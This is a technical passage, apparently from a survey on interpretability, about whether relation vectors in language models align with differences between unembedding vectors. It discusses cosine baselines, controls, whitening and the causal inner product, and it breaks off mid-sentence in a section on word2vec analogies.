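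The vector to compare with r is g ⊙ (u(target) − u(source)), where g contains the normalisation gains. The gains can change the vector's direction. For example, with a two-dimensional difference vector of (1, 1) and gains of 1 and 3, the cosine between the versions with and without gains is 0.89. Some software multiplies the gains into the unembedding matrix when it loads a model, and in that case the test should not apply them again. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of h's entries from each entry, so the test should do the same to the gain-adjusted difference. Its learned bias adds a constant to the gap between the two logits and doesn't affect the direction.

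The division by ρ is harder to remove, because adding r changes ρ. If r is half as long as h and at right angles to it, the sum is about 12% longer than h, so the rescaling shrinks everything by about 11%, including the existing gap. If r is parallel to h, adding it changes nothing after the rescaling. But the effect on direction seems small. Dunefsky and Cohan computed the directions in the hidden state that change chosen logit differences, with and without the normalisation, and the lowest cosine between the two was 0.998.

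One shortcut is to apply the final normalisation to r alone, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) does to find which tokens a function vector promotes. This works for ranking tokens, but it rescales every vector to a standard size, so the result no longer shows how far r would move the logits when added to a hidden state.

### Choosing the tokens

Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "Warsaw" with and without a leading space, each with its own unembedding vector. In the middle of a sentence the model normally predicts the version with the space, so that is the version to use for both sources and targets. Mixing the versions can create a spurious match. If every target has the space and no source does, all the difference vectors include the offset between the two kinds of token, and r will match them if it merely promotes tokens that begin with a space. Letter case causes the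 same problem, unless capitalisation is the relation under test.

The restriction to single tokens is severe. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) found that for most models, fewer than 1% of the dictionary forms in a multilingual word database are single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that Park and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no specific token pairs to use.

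Averaging the token vectors of a word with several tokens loses the order of the tokens. With Gemma 2's tokeniser, "ad" followed by "mit" is the English word "admit", while "mit" followed by "ad" is the Spanish "mitad" (half), so both words have the same average. Valois and colleagues therefore represent a word as an ordered sequence of vectors. This keeps the order, but two words with different numbers of tokens no longer have a simple difference vector.

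Another option is to use only the first token of a longer target, since the model has to predict that token next. Merullo and colleagues tested this with their vector for capitalising words, on 100 words whose capitalised form is one token and 100 whose capitalised form splits, as "Purple" does into "Pur" and "ple". The correct first token was less probable for the words that split, perhaps because "Pur" also begins many unrelated words. They also dropped verbs whose present and past forms start with the same token. The difference between the first-token vectors of such a verb is zero, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. First-token results are therefore best kept separate from single-token ones.

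Ambiguous words remain a problem. Feucht and colleagues compared hidden states, so they could put a fixed prefix before each word to bring out the intended sense. A prefix doesn't change an unembedding vector, so u(Georgia) is the same whether the right answer is Tbilisi or Atlanta.

### From cosines to logits

Let d be the difference vector with the gains included, and let r be the relation vector divided by ρ. If we ignore the change in ρ and the outputs of later layers stay the same, adding r raises Warsaw's logit relative to Poland's by the dot product r · d. This is the direct logit effect on the gap between target and source. The cosine is r · d divided by the lengths of both vectors.

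Suppose |d| is 2. If r has length 50 and a cosine of only 0.05 with d, it raises Warsaw's logit by 5 relative to Poland's, which multiplies the odds of Warsaw over Poland by about 150. If r has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, it raises Warsaw's logit by 1.6 relative to Poland's, which multiplies the odds by about 5. A relation vector can therefore have a large direct effect despite a small cosine, although most of the vector is then at right angles to d and has no direct effect on the gap between these two logits. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning, reports both the cosine and the dot product of a last-layer vector with the unembedding vectors of its ten top tokens. Tests of the displacement hypothesis should also report both.

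Neither number includes r's effect through later layers, which can be large even if r · d is zero. Suppose r comes from a middle layer and a later attention head multiplies what it reads by a matrix W. The head's output changes the gap by d · (W r), which equals (Wᵀd) · r. Dunefsky and Cohan show that, with the head's attention weights held fixed, the relevant direction for this route is Wᵀd, which may be very different from d. A relation vector aligned with Wᵀd could make the model produce "Warsaw" even if its cosine with the difference vector is 0.

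The test can count against the vector-match claim only if it compares d with r itself. The total shift in the final hidden state, which includes the later layers' response to r, has a positive dot product with d whenever the intervention works. If adding r changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw", the Warsaw logit minus the Poland logit has gone from negative to positive. This gap is the dot product of u(Warsaw) − u(Poland) with h\*, so the change in h\* must have a positive dot product with that difference, whatever mechanism caused it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured such total shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that vectors added at most layers produced similar ones, except for the vector added at the last layer.

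### Promoting the target or its whole class

In the earlier lookup example, r = u(Warsaw) scored 0.71 without being a displacement. With the same orthogonal vectors of equal length, r = −u(Poland) also scores 0.71, because lowering Poland's logit widens the gap between Warsaw's logit and Poland's. The score for r = u(Warsaw) is lower when the two words' vectors are similar. For example, if their cosine is 0.6, u(Warsaw) has a cosine of 0.45 with the difference vector.

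A relation vector can also score well by promoting a whole class of targets. Suppose every capital's vector is the sum of a part c common to all capitals and a part specific to that capital. Each part has length 1, all the parts are at right angles, and the countries' vectors have length √2 and are at right angles to everything else. The cosine between c and the difference vector is then 0.5 for every pair, which would be impressive for real vectors. But adding c raises every capital's logit by one, so the gap between Warsaw's logit and Beijing's doesn't change.

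After Merullo and colleagues inserted their vector for capitals, the model sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia, which would fit class promotion. More often, when the insertion failed, the country itself remained the top token.

However, a relation vector can both promote the class of answers and act as a displacement. In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model in which, ignoring noise, a target is a + b and its source is 0.1a + b. Here a marks answers to the task, and b, which is orthogonal to a, is what a source shares with its own target. The difference between target and source is 0.9a, so a relation vector r = a has a cosine of 1 with it. This r promotes all the answers equally, and the right one scores highest because the hidden state already contains b.

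Bu and colleagues based their model on two- and three-dimensional plots of vectors from GPT2-Medium, in which the answers aligned with the captured relation vector more than the source words did. These plots are fairly weak evidence for a precise displacement because they leave out most of a vector's length. Their model also allows only two answers per task, which makes the choice much easier than picking from nearly 200 capitals.

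The table compares these cases.

| Vector used as r | Cosine with target | Cosine with source | Cosine with difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own vector | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Source's own vector, reversed | 0 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Difference of two words at right angles | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Part common to all capitals, c | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Answer part a, where source and target share b | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1 |

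In the two rows with a true displacement, r matches the difference better than it matches either word alone, while in the other rows one of the words is the better match. The last column alone doesn't show this, so separate scores for target and source are the most important control. It helps to first subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from each word's vector, as Valois and colleagues do. A component that all tokens share raises all logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities, but it can distort the cosine between r and a single word's vector.

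No fixed r can select the right capital for every country through its direct effect on the logits. Adding r changes Warsaw's lead over Beijing by r · (u(Warsaw) − u(Beijing)), whether the prompt is about Poland or China. If the model uses one vector for the whole relation, its preference for Warsaw when the prompt is about Poland has to come from elsewhere, most simply from the hidden state. To test this, researchers can also check whether the hidden state already gives Warsaw a higher logit than the other capitals before the model adds r, even though "Poland" ranks first.

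### How large a cosine should be

In 4,096 dimensions, cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above zero. But the component of r along d then accounts for only 1% (0.1²) of r's squared length. A report that gives only one of these figures can make the result seem decisive or negligible.

The chance level is higher for the best match in a whole vocabulary than for a single chosen token. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports, for each layer, the highest cosine between a steering vector and any unembedding vector in the vocabulary. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 randomly oriented tokens, that maximum would be about 0.07, so a relation vector whose nearest token has a cosine of 0.07 is no closer to a token than a random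 vector would be.

Averaging over held-out pairs reduces the noise less than it would if the cosines were independent. The mean cosine between r and N difference vectors is the dot product of r, rescaled to length 1, with the average of the rescaled difference vectors. The length of that average is M, as before. For a random r, the mean cosine has a standard deviation of M/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. With 50 pairs and a concentration of 0.20, M is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.007. Treating the 50 cosines as independent would give 0.002, and a chance result would then appear to be more than three times as many standard deviations from zero as it is.

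M is also the highest mean cosine that any vector could achieve on those pairs, and it can be low. The GPT-2 vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested had a concentration of 0.071 on encyclopedic relations, so with 50 pairs no vector could have averaged more than about 0.30. Reaching 0.30 would require fitting the vector to those same pairs. If all the cosines between pairs were equal, the average of the other 49 difference vectors would score about 0.24 on a left-out pair. A mean cosine of 0.2 would then be close to the best one could expect from a relation vector taken from the model's activity, but it would be a poor match in a relation whose difference vectors were nearly parallel. Reporting the leave-one-out score for the same pairs helps the reader tell these cases apart.

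### Shuffled targets and other controls

Shuffling the targets, which was so useful for comparing difference vectors with one another, is much less useful with a fixed r. The mean dot product over the pairs is

mean of r · (tᵢ − sᵢ) = r · (mean target) − r · (mean source)

and the right-hand side does not depend on which target goes with which source. Shuffling can change the cosines only by changing the lengths of the difference vectors. If r is the step between the two clusters in the earlier example with a shared component, its cosine is 0.58 with the true difference vectors and 0.45 with the longer shuffled ones, although r contains no information about which capital belongs to which country.

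Shuffling the targets is informative if each prompt supplies its own vector. For the vector r(Poland) from the Poland prompt, the test compares its dot product with u(Warsaw) − u(Poland) to its dot product with u(Beijing) − u(Poland). If the dot product is consistently larger for the correct target, the vectors contain something specific to each answer. That would be evidence for a lookup and against a single displacement, although it could be mistaken for support for the displacement hypothesis.

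A more direct test of class promotion is to score the target-class mean on the held-out pairs in place of r. This mean is the average vector of the capitals in the extraction set, minus the vocabulary mean. If it scores as well as r, the test gives no evidence that r involves the source. One can also subtract r's component along this mean and recompute the cosine to see how much of the match remains. A class mean could score well for many relations, since the unembedding vectors of related words overlap. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) took 18 sentiment words and projected each word's unembedding vector onto the subspace spanned by the other 17. These projections were longer than projections onto subspaces spanned by 17 random tokens.

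A relation-by-relation matrix shows whether each relation vector matches its own relation's difference vectors better than those of other relations. Each row is a relation vector, each column is the set of held-out difference vectors for one relation, and each entry is the mean cosine between them. The displacement hypothesis predicts the highest values on the diagonal. If the vector for capitals matches the country-to-language differences almost as well as the country-to-capital differences, it may only represent "answer with a proper noun".

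*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a similar comparison for vectors that switch a model's answer from one fact in its prompt to another, based on the order of the facts. Vectors for the same change of position had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 across different relations, which suggests that they represent position rather than the relation. Vectors for different changes of position still had cosines of 0.18 to 0.38, which would have counted as very strong matches if judged against random vectors.

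Random directions are a weak control for r because real hidden states do not spread evenly over all dimensions. If r and the difference vectors lay mostly in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of a chance cosine would be about 0.1, instead of 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A better control is to take vectors from the same layer on unrelated prompts, average them over as many prompts as went into r, and rescale the result to r's length. Rescaling does not affect the cosine, but it does affect the direct logit effect. A random vector of length 50 in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the gap by about 1.6 logits when |d| is 2, so a long r needs an equally long control. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* rescaled vectors in this way when it applied one relation's vector to another relation. The rate at which the rescaled "eats" vector selected the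 intended fact was within five percentage points of the rate for each relation's own vector.

A confidence interval should come from resampling the pairs, keeping together any that share a word, and repeating the split and the extraction each time. Resampling prompt wordings as well would show whether r depends on the phrasing; Nadaf used eight templates for each of 12 tasks. Resampling only the held-out pairs while keeping r fixed can be misleading. Almost any vector has a small component along the direction that the difference vectors share, so its cosines may be consistently above zero, with a narrow interval, just by chance. Testing vectors from unrelated prompts shows how often that happens.

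### Published measurements

Published results for this exact test seem rare. None of the studies discussed here reports the cosine between a relation vector taken from the model's activity and u(target) − u(source) on held-out pairs. Merullo and colleagues plot the gap between the source's and the target's logits at each layer, which is related to the dot product, but they don't report cosines. Nadaf reports the fraction of a function vector's 50 most promoted tokens that are correct answers to the task, which measures promotion of the target class and ignores the source.

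*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest measurements. The tests used LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as "weak" and "heavy" in a sentence about why a man cannot lift his son. For each pair, they compared the difference between the model's vectors for the two contexts with the unembedding difference for the words that changed. The mean cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs, with a maximum of 0.161, and 0.011 for non-matching pairs, with a maximum of 0.081. The alignment is therefore somewhat specific to matching pairs, but at a cosine of 0.042, the unembedding difference accounts for less than 0.2% of the squared length of the context difference.

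Jiang and colleagues also compared the sentence pairs with 27 relations between words. The highest cosine was 0.311, between the male-to-female relation and a pair in which one sentence had "woman" where the other had "baby". Two sentence pairs about size (wide and narrow, short and tall) had cosines of just over 0.30 with the small-to-big relation. These are the three best results from a search over every combination, so they are not typical. The male-to-female match is also odd, since "woman" and "baby" differ mainly in age.

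In another experiment, they averaged the differences between the vectors for translations of the same passages and compared the result with the average unembedding difference for each of the 27 relations. The French–Spanish direction matched the French-to-Spanish word relation well, other language relations nearly as well, and unrelated ones poorly. But they used absolute cosines, so a vector pointing the opposite way would have scored just as well. Class promotion could also explain the match. A Spanish passage makes Spanish words more likely, and the average difference between Spanish words and their French equivalents is the mean Spanish vector minus the mean French vector, however the words are paired.

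All these vectors come from changing the text that the model reads. A function vector or a captured feedforward output comes from a model computing the answer to a question, and its cosine with the difference vector could be much higher or lower than 0.04.

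## How the choice of coordinates changes the cosine

The cosine between a relation vector and a difference vector also depends on the model's coordinates. The model's predictions don't determine those coordinates, so the same probabilities are compatible with both a cosine of 1 and one close to 0.

### Why softmax leaves angles open

Suppose we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A's transpose. Every logit stays the same:

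(A u(w)) · (A⁻ᵀ h\*) = u(w)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ h\* = u(w) · h\*

Every probability therefore stays the same too. Adding one constant vector to all the unembedding vectors does not change the probabilities either, so one can subtract the mean unembedding vector before any analysis, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) points out.

A change of coordinates multiplies difference vectors by A, as it does unembedding vectors. It multiplies a relation vector r by A⁻ᵀ, because the model adds r to a hidden state. For example, A = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first entry of every unembedding vector by 10 and divides the first entry of every hidden state by 10. This changes the difference vectors d₁ = (1, 1) to (10, 1) and d₂ = (1, −1) to (10, −1), and the relation vector r = (1, 1) to (0.1, 1).

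| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of d₁ with d₂ | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cosine of d₁ with 2d₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of r with d₁ | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cosine of r with d₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Dot product r · d₁ | 2 | 2 |

Difference vectors that are exactly parallel stay parallel, because A(kd) = k(Ad). The cosine between any other two difference vectors can change to almost anything, and the concentration score changes with it. Even if r is exactly parallel to a difference vector d, the two may not be parallel in the new coordinates. The dot product r · d stays the same, so the direct logit effect doesn't change, and neither does the sign of the cosine between r and d or whether it is zero.

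If r · d is positive, some choice of A makes the two vectors exactly parallel, so a cosine of 0.04 could become 1 without any change in the model's output. Having many pairs limits this, because the same A must apply to all of them. It can align r with the average difference vector, but it can align r with every difference vector only if those were already parallel. The exact form of the shared-direction claim therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, while the vector-match claim depends on how we choose to measure angles.

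If two models give identical probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, one invertible linear map must relate their final hidden states and another must relate their unembedding vectors. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) restates this theorem for a family of models that includes language models, and *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that GPT-class models line up very well after a fitted linear map. An invertible linear map keeps parallel differences parallel, but it can change a concentration of 0.2 to a different value. The theorem does not extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with very similar output distributions whose representations are far from linearly related.

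The same problem affects cosine similarity in recommender models. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that score an item for a user by a dot product. With one common training penalty, any rescaling of the separate dimensions gives an equally good solution. In one special case, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

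Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the effect on two small trained image classifiers by inserting an invertible map before the final layer and undoing it in the weights. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between hidden states changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, each image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. These modest changes reflect the maps Cain chose, and a map that stretched the space more unevenly would change the cosines more.

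### What normalisation, tied weights and training determine

In a real language model, the final normalisation restricts the choice of A more than the softmax formula alone does. This step divides the hidden state by ρ, the root mean square of its entries. An arbitrary A would change ρ by different factors for different hidden states, so the altered model could not compute the same function with the same kind of normalisation layer. Rotations preserve ρ, but they don't change any cosines.

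The learned gains are an exception. Doubling one gain and halving the matching entry of every unembedding vector leaves the logits unchanged, so the angles between raw unembedding vectors depend on how training happened to divide the scale between the gains and the vectors. Multiplying the gains into the unembedding vectors removes this dependence. With gains of 1 and 3, this changes the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to −0.8. The previous section recommended this step for comparisons with r, and it is just as necessary when comparing difference vectors with one another.

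Tied weights impose a similar restriction. A tied model adds a token's vector to the hidden state at the start and takes its dot product with the hidden state at the end. The vector must be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ for the first use and by A for the second, which is consistent only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

Training also favours some coordinates over others. Steck and colleagues found that penalising the size of each matrix separately, similar to weight decay in deep learning, makes the solution unique up to rotation. They left open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. In a language model, plain gradient descent changes each unembedding vector by a multiple of the current h\*, so unembedding vectors are partly made of hidden states. This is some reason to expect raw cosines between unembedding vectors and hidden states to be informative. The reason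 is weaker for most language models, because they are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every entry separately.

In reply to Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) attributed the problem to the training objective rather than the cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, stretching some axes and shrinking others would generally change those lengths, so the ambiguity does not arise. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the directions. Most language models do not fix the lengths of their unembedding vectors during training, and computing a cosine only normalises them afterwards. Bouhsine's argument also covers only stretches along the axes. In 4,096 dimensions, AᵀA has about 8.4 million free entries, so fixing the lengths of 128,000 token vectors would not by itself determine a general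 A.

The architecture and training procedure therefore pick out a set of coordinates, and raw cosines in a given model are not arbitrary. But nothing so far implies that angles in those coordinates correspond to relations between meanings.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the coordinates based on meaning. They start from binary concepts, such as male to female, that can change while everything else stays fixed. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-to-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

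A concept can have two different directions. The first, its unembedding representation, exists if the difference vectors of all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector, γ. γ then works as a probe, because for every pair the log odds of the target over the source are a positive multiple of γ · h\*, though the multiple can vary from pair to pair. The second, its embedding representation, is a direction λ among final hidden states. (The paper uses "embedding" for the final hidden state, not the input vector.) Adding λ to h\* raises the odds of the target and leaves the odds of every separable concept unchanged, so λ is the direction for steering (changing the output by adding a vector). These effects require λ to have a positive dot product with its own concept's γ and a dot product of zero with the γ of every separable concept.

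The unembedding difference for a concept can point in a very different direction from the hidden-state change that affects that concept alone. Suppose the difference γ is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for English-to-French. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" by one, but it also raises the logit of "roi" relative to "king" by one. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender and none on language, and the cosine between (1, −1) and the gender difference is 0.71.

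A causal inner product puts separable concepts at right angles. It replaces the ordinary dot product of x and y with xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. If γ(gender)ᵀ M γ(language) = 0, and the same holds for every other concept separable from gender, then Mγ(gender) has an ordinary dot product of zero with all of their vectors. Steering requires this, so Mγ gives the steering direction λ. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and M times (1, 0) is (1, −1).

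Finding M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assumed that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, its components along the steering directions of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a woman. They also assumed that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to form a basis, which means 4,096 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Even then, one free number per dimension remains, and they had no principle for choosing these. They used the simplest choice,

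M = Cov⁻¹,

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors, as Proietti and Lenci did in their study of parts and wholes, and then taking ordinary cosines.

One advantage of this choice does not depend on the assumptions about concepts. When A changes the unembedding vectors, Cov changes with them, and the whitened cosine between two difference vectors stays exactly the same. For a relation vector, the corresponding formula is

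cos(r, d) = r · d / ( √(rᵀ Cov r) √(dᵀ Cov⁻¹ d) )

The first square root is the standard deviation, over the whole vocabulary, of the logit changes that r causes directly. A relation vector therefore has a high cosine if it raises the target's logit relative to the source's by a large amount compared with how much it changes the other tokens' logits. This comparison is meaningful whether or not the model organises its concepts as Park and colleagues suppose.

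### Measurements and interventions in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, using 4 to 63 single-token pairs for each. Most of the concepts came from BATS, and the others included four translation relations and a change from frequent to infrequent words. The researchers used the causal inner product to project each pair's difference vector onto the average of the concept's other difference vectors, then compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The true pairs were substantially more aligned with the average than the random pairs were for every concept except thing-to-part, which Proietti and Lenci later retested.

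Country-to-capital, which has 15 pairs, is among the 26 that passed. This seems to support the displacement hypothesis more than GPT-2's near-chance score for encyclopedic relations does, but random pairs are an easier baseline to beat than shuffled ones. Shuffling the capitals in the whitened space would show whether the correct pairing matters.

They then compared the directions of different concepts. Most separable pairs were close to orthogonal, but verb forms overlapped with one another, as did translation relations. Raw cosines were broadly similar in Llama 2, which surprised them. They suggested that initialisation or training may favour unembedding vectors that spread about equally in all directions. In Gemma-2B, whitened cosines still followed the meanings of the concepts, but raw cosines did not. The raw angles were uninformative even though Gemma ties its weights, which restricts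 changes of coordinates to rotations.

The probing test used passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The final hidden state's dot product with the French-to-Spanish direction separated the two languages, but its dot product with the male-to-female direction did not.

The steering experiment used ChatGPT to generate prompts that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the", and kept 15 for which Llama 2 ranked "king" first. It then added increasing multiples of Cov⁻¹γ to the final hidden state. The gender vector raised "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely token. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" ranked first and "queen" second, so the vector seems to promote female words in general as well as the counterpart of "king".

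These interventions confirm that the vector has the predicted dot products with particular word pairs, but they don't test the addition claim. They take place after the last layer, so the change in the log odds of "queen" over "king" is just the direct logit effect, which anyone with the weights can calculate without running the model.

### Which vector the theory predicts

If the causal inner product is right, the best vector for turning a source into its target while leaving separable concepts alone is Cov⁻¹d, not d. The vector-match claim compares r with d, so it could fail even for a relation vector that meets the theory's requirements exactly. In the example with A = diag(10, 1), suppose the vocabulary has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and d is (10, 1). Then Cov⁻¹d is (0.1, 1), and the raw cosine between the two vectors is 0.20, while the whitened cosine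 is 1.

The more unevenly the unembedding vectors spread, the lower the raw cosine can be. If their variance is κ times as large in the widest direction as in the narrowest, the cosine between d and Cov⁻¹d can be as low as 2√κ/(κ + 1). This minimum is 1 for an even spread, 0.20 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000. A low raw cosine is therefore weak evidence against a displacement when the spread is very uneven, and stronger evidence when it is fairly even. Reporting the spread of the variances with the cosine would let readers judge how strong the evidence is.

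Adding d still raises the target relative to the source more than any other step of the same length, while Cov⁻¹d raises it the most for a given disturbance of the whole vocabulary. A model that has to avoid affecting unrelated words might use Cov⁻¹d, but it could also add a vector with side effects that later layers remove. Neither formula applies directly to a vector from a middle layer.

Having two candidate cosines also gives researchers two chances to find a match. It is safest to decide in advance which one is the main test and to apply the same transformation to the controls, such as target-class means and vectors from unrelated prompts. It is best to avoid whitening r with the covariance of the hidden states and d with the covariance of the unembedding vectors, because the dot product of the two whitened vectors generally no longer equals r · d, which breaks the connection with logits.

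### Centring, dominant directions and word frequency

Whitening usually begins with centring, or subtracting the vocabulary's mean vector. In some models, this greatly changes the cosines between individual words. Guha compared the embedding vectors of dozens of models and found one group in which the average cosine between two tokens was far from zero, typically 0.1 to 0.9. Two unrelated words in these models can look similar because their vectors share the same large mean. Nearly all the models in the group had tied embeddings.

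Difference vectors do not have this problem, since (t − m) − (s − m) = t − s for any mean m. Park and colleagues' concept directions are averages of differences, so a change of origin can't affect them. This casts some doubt on their explanation for the poor raw cosines in Gemma-2B, that tying makes the origin of the unembedding space meaningful. An uneven spread seems a more likely cause. Centring the difference vectors themselves, by subtracting the relation's average difference, would remove the shared direction that the test is meant to detect.

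Centring does not help when words vary much more along a few directions than along the others. Suppose one direction tracks word frequency and the targets on a list are consistently rarer than the sources, so that each difference vector has a component of length 2 along that direction and an unrelated part with a squared length of 8. The cosine between any two difference vectors is then 4/12, or 1/3, even if the pairs share only the drop in frequency. It would be the same for pairs taken from two lists with that drop, even if the lists were for different relations.

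Frequency seems to have this effect in Llama 2. The frequent-to-infrequent direction had large raw cosines with many concepts that should be separable from it, but these cosines were much smaller under the causal inner product. In the example, if the variance along the frequency direction is 16 times that along the others, whitening divides the shared step by 4 and the cosine falls from 1/3 to 0.03. Choosing sources and targets of similar frequency would avoid the problem without changing coordinates, but it would shorten the list.

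A dominant direction can also inflate other measures of linearity. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses R² to measure the share of a representation's variance that a sum of separate concept parts explains. In a constructed two-dimensional example, a representation that was not such a sum had a high R² because one direction dominated, and whitening reduced the score to 0.509. A representation that was such a sum scored 1 before and after whitening.

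Whitening can distort the result too. It shrinks high-variance directions, whether the variance comes from frequency or from a relation that matters, such as the difference between nouns and verbs, and it enlarges low-variance directions, including any that contain mostly noise. Since Cov weights all tokens equally, a word fragment or a token that rarely occurred in training influences the result as much as a common word. A relation that passes only after whitening is worth rechecking with a covariance computed from ordinary words alone.

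### Near-orthogonality after whitening

The strongest criticism of the causal inner product is about the evidence that separable concepts are orthogonal under it. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to hierarchies of categories and to categories with no natural opposite, such as animals. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reran their code on other word lists. Joy and sadness came out almost orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to have a clearly negative cosine. Categories of randomly chosen objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were category vectors from an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

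Whitening pushes token vectors towards right angles, and can make them almost exactly orthogonal when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, and much of the remaining near-orthogonality in them comes from the high dimension of the space. Cosines between random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, for example, have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Lee and colleagues likewise conclude in their survey that these two effects weakened the earlier evidence for orthogonality between separable concepts.

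The leave-one-out result is less vulnerable. If whitening made all the token vectors orthogonal, difference vectors with no word in common would also be orthogonal, and the true pairs would align no better than random ones. Whitening alone therefore makes a shared direction within a relation harder to find. Something else must explain the alignment found for 26 concepts, though clusters may turn out to account for much of it.

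In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied all 28 pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using single-token translations. Most pairs of translation directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledged the criticism that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this and looked instead at the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. This is better evidence, because a random matrix would not produce larger overlaps for related languages. But related languages also share spellings, and sometimes whole tokens, so part of the overlap may come from the word lists. Adding the directions to hidden states shifted the log odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the generated text.

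### A geometry that depends on the prompt

Three of the original authors have since revised the theory in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They object that logit differences are not probabilities, so a vector can raise the logit of "queen" relative to "king", leave the difference between "King" and "king" unchanged, and still make an unrelated word the most likely one. They also describe adding a probe vector to a hidden state as a "type mismatch", the same point that Yao and colleagues made about displacements and readout vectors.

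Their alternative, dual steering, replaces the covariance over the whole vocabulary with one that weights each token by its current probability. Given a probe β for the concept, each small step Δ solves

Cov(u | h\*) Δ = ε β

where ε sets the size of the step. The method then recomputes the probabilities and repeats. Park and colleagues proved that this path changes the concept while disturbing the rest of the distribution as little as possible, provided the probe captures the concept perfectly and the probabilities split into a concept part and an independent remainder. They concede that real probes have no guarantee of meeting the first condition.

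The earlier recipe is the special case where h\* is zero. All tokens are then equally likely and the weighted covariance is the ordinary one, so the first step is Cov⁻¹d. At the opposite extreme, the model gives practically all its probability to Poland and Warsaw. Its weighted covariance is then nonzero only along d, so the equation has no unique solution. Park and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance. With β = d, the step then points along d. The raw difference vector is therefore the right comparison when the source and target tokens have practically all the probability, and it becomes less suitable as other tokens gain probability.

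In tests on Gemma-3-4B, both dual steering and adding the probe made the model express the target concept. When the prompt called for a verb such as "maintain", dual steering shifted the probability to "maintains", while adding the probe gave much of it to unrelated tokens such as "to" during the shift. Across concepts including verb forms and English-to-French, dual steering better preserved the rest of the distribution.

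Simple addition did better when the vector was the mean difference between final hidden states for contrasting prompts, such as "She is the" and "He is the". With that vector, the total probability of the concept's word pairs often stayed steady, although the ranking of other tokens could still shift. This fits the theory, because a difference between hidden states is the right kind of vector to add to a hidden state. Function vectors and captured feedforward outputs are also of this kind, so they need no correction before addition. The correction matters when comparing them with u(target) − u(source), and under the revised theory, the right correction differs from prompt to prompt.

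## Why training can make differences parallel

Exactly parallel difference vectors stay parallel in any coordinates, so their parallelism must reflect something in the model's probabilities. Several theories attribute it to the statistics of the training text. If they are right, Warsaw − Poland can be parallel to Beijing − China because of how the four words are distributed in text, whether or not the model adds a vector when it answers a question about capitals.

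### Equal ratios give equal differences

The simplest version of the argument is about word2vec, which learns two vectors for each word: a word vector v and a context vector c, used when the word appears near another. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, start from an earlier result by Levy and Goldberg. If training fits the data perfectly, then for any word w and any nearby word x,

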